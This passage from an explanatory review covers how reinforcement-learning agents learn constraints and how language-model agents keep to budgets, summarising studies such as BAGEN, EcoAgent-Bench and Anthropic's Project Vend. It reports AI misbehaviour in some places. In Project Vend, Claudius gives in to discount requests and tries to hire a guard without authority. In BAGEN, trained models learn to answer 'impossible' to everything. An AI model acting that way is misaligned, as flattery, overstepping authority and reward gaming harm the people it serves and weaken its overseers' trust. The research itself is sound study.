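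GPT-3.5 first rewrites a wordy or vague constraint as a short, clear one. A smaller model based on BERT then converts this into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. A program uses templates to describe the agent's situation in words, and the smaller model converts this description too. If the two embeddings are similar enough, the program counts a violation. For example, "Stay out of the lava" should match "the agent is standing on lava" much better than "the agent is standing on grass".

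These predictions caught 98 percent of violations, and about one alarm in ten was false. On a map filled with lava except for one winding path, the agent averaged 3.2 violations per episode, compared with 6.8 when the researchers left out the rewriting step. In some tasks, the agent broke limits less often than agents trained on the true costs. Lou and colleagues suggest that the false alarms made it more careful.

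Asking GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 directly whether the agent had broken the rule gave worse results, though GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. Current models are far more capable, so this comparison may no longer hold.

The method is less suited to budgets than HazardWorld's interpreter is. It compares a sentence with a single moment, so it can detect that the agent is standing on lava, but not that this is the agent's sixth visit. The constraints in these tests named a hazard to avoid, and the researchers set the permitted total separately, as a number.

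*From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) also covers limits that depend on a running total. In one example, the agent has 10 health points and loses 3 each time it touches lava. The sentence stating this limit doesn't mention that the agent can survive three touches but not four, so the agent would have to work that out. The paper's program compares the sentence with the agent's whole history. It learns to do this from recorded histories, each paired with a sentence describing a limit that the agent broke.

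The program also spreads the cost over the steps that led to the violation. In the best case, agents trained this way broke limits a quarter as often as agents trained on the true cost function, for comparable reward. The estimated cost probably worked better because it can rise with each touch of lava. The true cost in these tasks stayed at zero until the step that broke the limit, so the first three touches added nothing to it.

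A language model can also write the cost function. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), the model receives a description of the danger and of what the agent observes, then writes a short program that returns 1 for unsafe observations and 0 for safe ones. The model is told to make the program somewhat "more conservative" by also counting near misses as unsafe. The program checks one observation at a time, so it could enforce a budget only if the observation included the total spent so far.

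Writing a program once is much cheaper and faster than consulting a language model at every step. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) puts a GPT-4 call at roughly 1 to 10 cents and 1 to 10 seconds. Even at the low end, checking the 25 million steps of policy training in HazardWorld would cost $250,000 and take 289 days if the calls ran one after another. The same paper warns that language models can write reward functions that look plausible but are wrong. A cost function could be wrong in the same way, and the mistake would affect every episode.

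### What an expert leaves alone

People also learn limits by watching others keep them. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to infer limits from recordings of an expert. It assumes that the reward the expert was pursuing is known, and looks for things the expert avoided even though they would have earned reward.

A typical method first trains an agent on the reward alone and compares its behaviour with the expert's. It then raises the penalty for anything the agent does that the expert doesn't, and retrains the agent. It repeats the comparison and retraining until the two behave alike.

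Suppose a program watches a shopper for ten weeks, and she never buys the eight-dollar wine. She may be short of money, she may dislike wine, or her doctor may have forbidden it. All three explanations predict the same shopping baskets, so by Bayes' rule another ten weeks of identical baskets would leave their relative probabilities unchanged. A change in her circumstances would be more informative. If she still didn't buy the wine in a week when she had a hundred dollars to spend, lack of money would be a poor explanation. But a program that has only recordings of her shopping can't arrange such a week.

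Inverse constrained reinforcement learning takes a person's reward as given, so it can't discover that she avoids something because she dislikes it. If the given reward wrongly treats wine as something she enjoys, the program may infer from her not drinking it that wine is banned. The three-year-olds who saw a rule in a stranger's single action made a somewhat similar mistake.

The same assumption can help a program estimate a spending limit. If the shopper's weekly totals are 14, 17, 18 and 19 dollars, the totals alone show only that her limit is at least 19. Suppose the program also knows that she buys another two-dollar snack whenever she can. One more snack would have brought her 19-dollar week to 21, so her limit must be below 21. However, if she always keeps five dollars in reserve, the program will put the limit about five dollars too low.

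The recordings therefore have to come from somebody who is both safe and very good at earning reward. Low and Kumar (2025) point out in *TRACES* that such recordings are hard to collect because people make unsafe choices and miss opportunities.

Recordings of mistakes can be useful if somebody marks them as mistakes. Chua and colleagues infer both the reward and the constraints from good examples and bad ones, such as a player in a text game who drinks poison and dies. In a small proof-of-concept navigation test, their agent broke fewer limits after the danger zones moved. In the shopping example, if one record showed the shopper getting into trouble after spending 22 dollars, an agent could place her limit between 19 and 22 dollars without assuming anything about how much she likes snacks.

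### Learning from a stop signal

A teacher who watches the agent can respond to mistakes that no expert would make. Saunders and colleagues used human interventions to train a program that blocked dangerous actions. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, instead have the agent work out from stop signals where the danger is. They assume that the teacher stops the agent with probability

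P(stop) = 1 − e^(−αD)

D is the danger the teacher expects if the agent carries on as it is, with the weight given to danger multiplied by γ for each step further into the future. A larger α or γ describes a more cautious teacher.

Suppose α is 1, γ is 0.8, and the agent is heading for a single hazard with a cost of 1. The chance of a stop is 63 percent at the hazard, 28 percent five steps before it and 10 percent ten steps before it. With γ at 0.98, the chance ten steps before the hazard would be 56 percent.

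The agent therefore has to find the hazards that best explain where the teacher stopped it and where the teacher let it continue, rather than treat each stop as a sign that its current position is dangerous. To do this, it interprets each signal using a model of how the teacher decides, which is a very simple theory of mind.

In the test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among five hazards. It had already learned to reach the goal, but not to avoid the hazards. After 100 sessions with the teacher, of ten pieces of feedback each, the robot earned about five times as much reward as the best of three agents that had trained without a teacher.

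But the teacher was a program that used the same formula the robot assumed, so the robot's assumption was correct from the start. The researchers tested the formula separately by showing 100 volunteers nine videos of a robot and asking when they would stop it. In three of the four videos with reported results, the formula came close to the median answer for at least one of the values of γ they tried. This test is lenient because a different value could fit each video. The virtual dogs that collected treats instead of going into the house show what can happen when an agent's assumptions about how people teach are wrong.

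A stop signal would be as ambiguous as a scolding for teaching a budget. If a parent stops an agent from buying a third five-dollar lunch, the agent might conclude that lunches are dangerous.

### One verdict on a whole week

Feedback can be vaguer still, as when a parent looks at the balance on Sunday and says "you overspent" without mentioning any particular purchase. In Low and Kumar's method, TraCeS, each run of behaviour gets a single label, safe or unsafe. The agent isn't told what the limit is or how much each action counts towards it, so it has to learn from many labelled runs which steps make a run unsafe.

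A neural network estimates, after each step, the probability that the run is still safe. The score for a step is the new probability divided by the previous one. Suppose the estimate is 0.95 after Monday's spending, 0.90 after Tuesday's and 0.30 after Wednesday's. Tuesday scores about 0.95 (0.90/0.95) and Wednesday about 0.33 (0.30/0.90), so the method attributes most of the drop to Wednesday's spending. A day without spending leaves the probability unchanged and scores 1.

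The scores multiply to give the probability that the whole run is safe, so the network can learn them from labels on whole runs. The agent then trains with these scores as its costs, aiming to keep at least 90 percent of its runs safe. The method assumes that an unsafe run can never become safe again, so it couldn't represent a refund.

The researchers tested this on 12 simulated-robot tasks with a hidden cost limit of 25. The network assigned most of the blame to the steps just after the total cost passed 25, and little to stretches with no cost. The trained agents' average cost was within the limit in every task, though individual runs could still have gone over. In seven of the eight tasks with the most detailed results, they earned 79 to 99 percent as much reward as an agent that was given the costs and the limit, and in the eighth they earned more.

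Low and Kumar also tried a model that estimated a cost for each step and a single budget for the whole run. This is closer to how a person thinks about a budget, but it failed to produce a safe agent in at least six of the 12 tasks. They blame the labels, which would stay the same if every run cost 10 more and the budget were also 10 higher. The labels therefore can't determine the true numbers, whereas a shopper can read the costs from price tags.

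### Rules that people write and then break

Experts can also write a limit as a formula. Barez, Hasanbieg and Abbate (2023), in *System III*, use rules such as

for every hazard: distance from agent to hazard ≥ minimum distance

A neural network predicts the agent's next state, and the agent earns an extra point if that state satisfies the rule. In simulated-robot tasks, these agents satisfied their rules 95 percent of the time and earned more reward than two kinds of agent trained with the Lagrangian method, which satisfied theirs 83 percent of the time.

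The researchers ran only three training runs per task, and none of the rules was a budget. In a task where a robot had to press a button, the formula also required the robot to stay near the button, and the agents trained on the formula instead of the ordinary reward. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a better description of the goal.

People who write a limit as a formula often leave out the exceptions. In *Discovery, Evaluation, and Exploration of Human Supplied Options and Constraints*, Rosalia, Tokadlı and colleagues (2015) interviewed and observed Pac-Man players to collect rules about what to do and what not to do. The best players' two "don't do" rules were to avoid ghosts and not to leave a quarter of the board before eating all the food there. But the players didn't always follow their own rules.

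The researchers gave the rules to reinforcement learning agents. An agent that always obeyed both rules did worse than one that obeyed only the ghost rule. The best agent always avoided ghosts but could sometimes leave a quarter of the board early. It beat the agent that had only the ghost rule by somewhere between 5 and 277 points on average. Agents that defied the ghost rule did very badly.

The food rule was therefore useful even though strict obedience was harmful. The best agent was free to break it 20 percent of the time at first, and this share rose steadily to 100 percent by the end of training. Because the rule guided only the agent's early learning, it was closer to advice than to a constraint.

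Rosalia and colleagues believe that the limits people give often have important exceptions. Two rules in one game are weak evidence for this, and the food rule concerns strategy, not safety. Still, many everyday budgets do seem to have such exceptions. A parent who says "make it last until Sunday" would hardly want a child to walk home alone at night to save the bus fare. The child can guess this because it knows why the parent set the limit, whereas an agent with only the formula would have to test the rule by breaking it. The procedure that Rosalia and colleagues propose for finding out which rules to defy relies on such tests, and it assumes that the agent can experiment safely.

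### The human effort behind each method

The studies used different tasks, so their results don't show which method prevents the most violations. They do give an idea of how much work each method would require from people.

| Method | What people or a script supplied | Limits tested |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with true costs (Yang and colleagues) | 787 training sentences for the grid, plus a program for the true costs | Budgets of 0 to 5 entries, distances, sequences |
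| Sentences with pretrained models (Lou and colleagues) | 20 constraints per task, templates for describing situations, pairs of constraints marked as similar or different | Hazards to avoid |
| Stop signals (Poletti and colleagues) | 1,000 pieces of feedback from a simulated teacher | Hazards to avoid |
| Labels on whole runs (Low and Kumar) | About 2,700 to 5,800 labels per task from a script | A total of 25 |
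| Written rules (Barez and colleagues) | A formula for each task | Distances, positions and angles |

Yang and colleagues spent about $1,500 on HazardWorld, or 45 cents for each of the 3,365 sentences they kept across the grid and robot versions. The labels for TraCeS cost almost nothing because a script produced them. If a person labelled the runs instead, at 30 seconds each, one task would take between 23 and 49 hours. An expert might write a formula in a few minutes, but would need to know how the environment represents distances or money. Most people who want to set a limit for a household robot wouldn't know that.

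The methods also differ in how much work people have to repeat when the limit changes. An expert with a formula only has to change one number. Low and Kumar's agent would need a new set of labels, because the old ones describe the old limit. The HazardWorld agent would need only a new sentence, as long as the new limit was one of the six numbers it had trained on.

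## Language-model agents with a budget to keep

Unlike the HazardWorld agent, a language-model agent can understand limits such as "up to seven times" or "within 2,500 tokens" without special training. Testing such an agent with a budget can therefore help show whether understanding a limit is enough for the agent to keep to it.

### Predicting what a task will cost

Someone who has spent six of her ten dollars by Wednesday has to judge whether the other four will last until Sunday. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents can make this kind of judgement about their own work. The five models tested were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B.

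Each model worked in four environments. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes onto targets and has 2,500 tokens to finish the puzzle. In Search-R1, it answers questions that can take several searches, within 3,500 tokens. In SWE-bench, it has to repair real software. In Warehouse, it runs an electronics distributor using real sales data, with limits on money, time and storage space.

The agent first does the whole task without a budget, while a program records each turn and the resources it uses. The researchers then show the same model the record up to a given turn and the total used so far. They ask whether it can still succeed within the limit and, if so, how much more it will need. The model must answer with a range or the word "impossible".

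The questions come after the agent has finished working, so answering them doesn't use up the budget. But the agent had no reason to economise while it worked, so BAGEN measures how well it can foresee its budget use rather than whether it can limit it.

When a run succeeded, each range gets a score. A range that misses the true amount scores zero, and one that contains it scores

1 − (top of range − bottom of range) ÷ true amount

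with zero as the minimum. Suppose the agent needed 1,000 more tokens. A range of 800 to 1,200 scores 1 − 400/1,000 = 0.6, and a range of 950 to 1,050 scores 0.9. A range of 500 to 900 scores zero because it is too low. A range of 400 to 1,500 also scores zero, because it is wider than the amount itself and would hardly help anybody plan.

Models that were better at a task were not reliably better at estimating the budget it required. In Search-R1, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 75.8 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 71.1 percent of the time, but Sonnet's ranges contained the true amount in 36.5 percent of cases, compared with 23.1 percent for Opus. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and budget estimation, although they give this figure for more than one measure of estimation. Across the 15 pairings of model and environment that have a success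 rate in their results table, success has a correlation of about 0.44 with how often the ranges contained the true amount. That correlation drops to roughly zero when Qwen3-235B, the weakest model, is excluded.

All five models tended to be optimistic. In each of the 20 model-environment pairs, the estimates that missed were more often too low than too high. Within an environment, weaker models were generally more optimistic than stronger ones.

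On runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of their budget, or 1,500 tokens with a limit of 2,500. Their predictions of success fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when stopping would save little of the budget.

For money, a very simple rule often did about as well as the agents. It assumes that spending will continue at the same rate:

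remaining cost = (spent so far ÷ turns so far) × total turns − spent so far

A person who spends four dollars in the first two days of a week would expect, at the same rate, to spend ten more over the other five. In Warehouse, this rule often estimated total cost about as well as the agents did. The agents usually estimated storage space better than the rule did, especially early in a run, so they weren't only assuming that the rate so far would continue.

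Even late warnings could have saved tokens. If a program had ended each run the first time the agent answered "impossible", it would have saved between 28 and 64 percent of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model. The success rate would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because the models sometimes answered "impossible" on tasks they could finish. Savings would have been largest with GPT-5.2 Instant, but it also gave the most false alarms, in 6.6 percent of the checks on runs that later succeeded. Among the tasks, savings would have been largest in Warehouse and SWE-bench and close to zero in Search-R1, where most runs ended too soon for early stopping to help.

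### Learning to recognise a hopeless task

Lin and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these estimates for simple Sokoban puzzles, using 794 examples of partly finished puzzles labeled with the correct answer. Its accuracy at predicting whether the agent could still finish rose from 25.5 percent to about 90 percent.

The starting figure is surprisingly low, because half the test cases were possible and half were impossible, so a model that always gave the same answer would have been right half the time. The untrained model probably gave many answers in a form the program could not use, and part of the gain may have come from learning how to answer. Lin and colleagues also conclude that the model already had this ability and mainly needed the right format.

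Estimating an amount was harder to learn. Before training, 10.5 percent of the model's ranges contained the true number of tokens. After supervised examples and then reinforcement learning, 47 percent did, and the middle of the range was typically off by 28 percent. The width of the ranges in the examples strongly affected how cautious the model became. When those ranges extended 10 percent either side of the true number, the model's own ranges contained it only 26 percent of the time. When they extended 1,000 tokens either side, the model's ranges were right more than 90 percent of the time but were too wide to be much use.

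Reinforcement learning without the supervised examples failed completely. In some runs the model learned to answer "impossible" to everything, and in another it gave single numbers where the task required a range.

The reward scheme helps explain why. A correct "impossible" earned 0.2 points, while a range that contained the true amount could earn up to 1.8, depending on how narrow it was. Lin and colleagues chose these numbers to discourage the model from always giving up. But if half the cases are impossible, always giving up earns an average of 0.1 points per question. If the model instead always gives a range, and 10.5 percent of its ranges on possible cases are right, as before training, it earns points on about one possible case in ten and none on the impossible ones. When each range is half as wide as the true amount, a correct one earns 0.9 points, so the model averages about 0.05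 points per question, half of what it would earn by always giving up.

A learner with the wrong starting habits had much the same problem in the ten-token game. A few hundred examples gave the model a starting point from which reward could improve it, but not a general ability to budget. When Lin and colleagues tested models on a different kind of task from the one they were trained on, the models earned only 17 to 36 percent as much reward as on the original task. They seem to have learned mostly how much of the budget a particular kind of task uses.

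### When to pay for an expensive tool

An agent also has to decide which actions are worth their price. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) contains 304 tasks, each with a budget and a price for every action. Searching local documents costs 18 units, reading one costs 22, searching the web costs 70, using a deep research tool costs 260, and calling a human costs 520.

Some tasks reward spending little. In one, an agent with 90 units has to find out who introduced a fourteenth-century notation system. The local documents contain the answer, and a script that used only cheap tools spent 82 units. Other tasks require spending a lot. In one, the agent has 480 units to work out which comics brand a song from a 1977 album refers to. Only deep research can find the answer, which brings the total to about 322 units. GPT-5.4 searched the local documents and the web, spent 228 units and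 gave up.

An agent passes a task only if it answers correctly, consults the evidence and stays within the budget. Claude Sonnet passed 24.0 percent of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro 17.4 percent and GPT-5.4 3.9 percent.

On the tasks that cheap tools could solve, Sonnet went over budget 74 percent of the time and Gemini 99 percent. The agents could read the limit, so these were plain violations, but they were often small. With a budget of 90 units and a cheap route that uses about 82, reading one extra document breaks the limit. In a separate comparison with the same budget, Gemini spent 116 units on average and Sonnet 122.

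GPT-5.4 had the opposite problem. It spent an average of 97 units per task, less than half as much as Sonnet, but succeeded so rarely that it spent about 2,500 units per success, compared with about 860 for Sonnet. It never used the deep research tool on the 115 tasks that needed it.

Wu and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.4 was simply short of money by running those 115 tasks with budgets of 202, 370 and 644 units. Only the two larger budgets could cover the necessary research. GPT-5.4 used the tool in none of the tasks with the smallest budget, one with the middle budget and three (about 3 percent) with the largest. But it made no tool call in 64 to 79 percent of these runs, and runs without any searching reveal little about how it would weigh a price against a budget.

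All three models spent more on the cheap tasks when their budgets were larger. Gemini's use of deep research rose from 1.4 to 19.4 percent, although these tasks did not need it. Mental budgets can have a similar effect on people.

An overall success rate can hide this kind of mistake. Wu and colleagues wrote a script that always paid for deep research and always received the correct answer. It passed 76.3 percent of all tasks, but only 12 percent of those that rewarded restraint. Similarly, a low bill can come from careful choices or from giving up early. Wu and colleagues therefore distinguish staying within a budget from using the budget to make decisions.

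Agents working in coding programs did much better, and Claude Code with Opus 4.8 succeeded on 65.1 percent of the tasks. But the researchers could not record which priced actions these agents chose. Every run stayed below the substitute limit, which they calculated afterwards from running time and file changes, so the results measure how often the agents answered correctly but not how well they limited their spending.

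### Finding the cheapest route

In *CostBench*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2025) set no spending limit and asked agents to complete travel-planning tasks as cheaply as possible. Each task is a chain of steps, such as identifying a traveller's preferences, searching for options and narrowing them down. A tool for a single step costs between 15 and 25 units. Other tools combine several steps, at a price slightly above or below the total for the separate steps. For example, two steps priced at 18 and 21 units might cost 38 together, a saving of one unit.

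To be sure of finding the cheapest route, the agent has to compare every way of dividing the chain. If there is a combined tool for every group of neighbouring steps except the whole chain, a five-step task has 15 possible routes and an eight-step task has 127. GPT-5 followed the cheapest route in 95.5 percent of the five-step tasks and 74.8 percent of the eight-step ones. Models that listed more routes generally did better.

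Counting only exact matches with the cheapest route treats a slightly more expensive route as a failure. On eight-step tasks, GPT-5 spent on average only about 0.3 units more than the minimum, while a single basic step costs at least 15. A simple program could find the cheapest route almost instantly from the price list, so an agent that can write code might do better to write one than to compare 127 routes in text.

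Price changes caused more difficulty. In some versions of the test, prices changed partway through a task without notice, so the agent had to detect the change before it could make a new plan. GPT-5 followed the cheapest route in only 34.9 percent of the hardest of these tasks. Price changes hurt performance more than bans on certain tools did, even though the bans altered the best route more. This may be because responding to a message about a ban was easier for the models than rechecking prices they had already read. Similarly, a shopper who has planned a meal at home may not look at the price tags again.

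### Keeping the balance in view

Sootla and colleagues found that agents underspent when they could not see their balance. Language-model agents that search the web behave similarly. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 100 searches and 100 page visits for each question in a difficult web-research test. The agent used about 14 searches and one or two page visits on average, then either settled on an answer or got stuck.

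Liu and colleagues added a short note, the Budget Tracker, after every tool result, listing how many times the agent has used each tool and how many uses remain. With a budget of 10 uses per tool, the agent answered 12.8 percent of the questions correctly with the tracker and 10.3 percent without it. Without the tracker, it needed a budget of 100 uses per tool to reach 12.6 percent. That cost 9.9 cents per question, compared with 6.8 cents with the tracker and the budget of 10.

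The tracker improved accuracy slightly in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of questions, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. The note also includes encouragement to make the best use of resources, and the agent gets some advice at the start about how to spend at different budget levels. The improvement may therefore come partly from this encouragement. The note comes just before the agent has to choose, as did the reminder that helped some preschoolers save their marbles.

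The system ended each run when either tool's budget ran out, so the agent couldn't overspend. The experiment shows that a visible balance helps an agent use its budget, but it didn't test whether the agent would stop at a limit it could break.

Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, leave less of the budgeting to the language model. Their system follows several lines of inquiry, and after each step the model scores how much closer that line has come to an answer. A separate program then chooses which line to continue, giving each one the weight

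weight = value^(1/r)

where r is the fraction of the budget that remains. If the agent has separate budgets for tools and tokens, r comes from whichever is closer to running out.

Suppose one line has a value of 0.8 and another 0.4. With the whole budget left, the program picks the better line 67 percent of the time. With half left, it does so 80 percent of the time, and with a fifth left, 97 percent. The agent can try less promising ideas early but has to concentrate on its best one near the end. If the tool budget runs out before the agent has an answer, the program makes it answer from the evidence it has already collected.

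With five tool calls, this system gave exactly the right answer to 33.8 percent of questions on average. The comparison method, which answered each question repeatedly and chose the most common answer, reached 33.4 percent with 20 calls. That method counted only completed attempts, so some of the system's advantage at five calls may come from forcing an answer in time.

A test with ten calls gives clearer evidence that the budget rule itself helps. A version that scored its steps but ignored the remaining budget answered 30.9 percent of questions correctly, and adding the budget rule raised this to 38.8 percent. The designers put the rule in the program around the language model, so the model itself did not have to become better at budgeting.

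### A language model runs a shop

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a language model ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop began as a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Andon Labs, which evaluates the safety of AI systems, helped set it up and restocked it.

The first shopkeeper was Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers through the messaging service Slack. The software developer Simon Willison quotes some of its instructions in *Project Vend*. It was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

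Claudius lost money anyway. It offered metal cubes at prices it had not researched, and the shop's steepest loss came from buying many of them and selling them for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

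Claudius also gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. Anthropic reports that an employee asked why the shop offered staff 25 percent off when 99 percent of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to get rid of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

The bankruptcy warning covered only the final result of many bad decisions. Nobody normally has to tell a shopkeeper not to sell things below cost. Claudius could discuss the problem sensibly when somebody raised it, but it did not reliably apply the same reasoning to the next customer. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests. Anthropic also blamed poor tools and difficulty with learning and memory, since the shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once.

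In the later phase, Anthropic used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and gave the shopkeeper better tools. The inventory system now always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could check suppliers' prices in a web browser and collect payment before placing an order. New instructions made it research the price and delivery time before answering a request. Prices went up and customers waited longer, but money-losing weeks became rare.

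Anthropic also added a manager, another Claude agent named Seymour Cash. Afterward, discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items halved. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, refunds tripled, and store credits doubled. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite this manager. The two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots, whereas the adviser in the safety proofs described earlier protects a learner because it has information the learner lacks.

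Even when the accounts looked healthier, the agents made mistakes that a visible balance would not have prevented. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. After reports of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire a security officer for $10 an hour. The offer was below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

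Such mistakes clearly happen, but it is impossible to tell from a single shop which change fixed them. Anthropic changed the models, tools, instructions and staff over overlapping periods, and employees also grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals. Anthropic plausibly considers the new procedures among the most effective changes, but it did not test them separately. It also judged that Claudius did worse than a human manager would have, without giving a human the same fridge and customers.

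Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, which preceded Project Vend, tests language models in a simulated vending-machine business. Researchers can restart the same business many times and change only the model or only the tools, which would help separate their effects. But someone has to invent the simulated customers. Anthropic started Project Vend, a real shop, partly because it expected people to do things that a simulation would leave out.

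### Possible reasons for the failures

Poor tracking of the running total explains some of these results. A web-search agent did better when it could see its remaining calls, and Claudius probably made fewer sales at a loss because it could see what it had paid. But the models in BAGEN underestimated what the rest of the work would require, even though the researchers gave them their usage so far. The student with ten dollars can read the price of Saturday's lunch, but an agent repairing software can't know in advance how many attempts the repair will take.

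A lack of relevant training seems to explain more. A model's training text may contain plenty of advice on household budgets, but it can hardly include the number of tokens that particular model will need for a Sokoban puzzle. The model has to learn this from records of its own work, and training on a few hundred of them made Qwen2.5-7B much better at judging whether a task was still possible. The poor transfer between tasks also fits this explanation. For Claudius, the problem may have been training that encouraged it to please each customer at the shop's expense.

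Some people spend less because paying feels unpleasant, but the lack of that feeling is probably not the main reason agents overspend. If it were, agents should mostly spend too much, and GPT-5.4 and the web-search agents often spent too little. Brown's thirsty students also drank too early even though they felt the consequences. A penalty during training might partly do for agents what discomfort does for people, but none of these experiments tested this directly, because none trained an agent to spend less.

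The design of the tests explains some of the low scores. EcoAgent-Bench leaves very little slack on its cheap tasks, and its main results come from one attempt per task with one set of instructions. CostBench counts a slightly more expensive route as a failure. On ARC-AGI-3, changing how a model's memory worked greatly improved a poor score, and a similar change could raise scores here too.

BAGEN, EcoAgent-Bench and CostBench also include no human scores on the same tasks in their main results. In EcoAgent-Bench, people only reviewed tasks and checked the grading. Some people would probably read one document too many with eight units left, or underestimate how long a software repair would take. Without human scores, these tests can show that agents budget badly by the designers' standards, but not that they budget worse than people.

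GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 are newer than the models in these studies and may budget better. But in BAGEN, models that were better at a task were not reliably better at estimating how much budget it would need.
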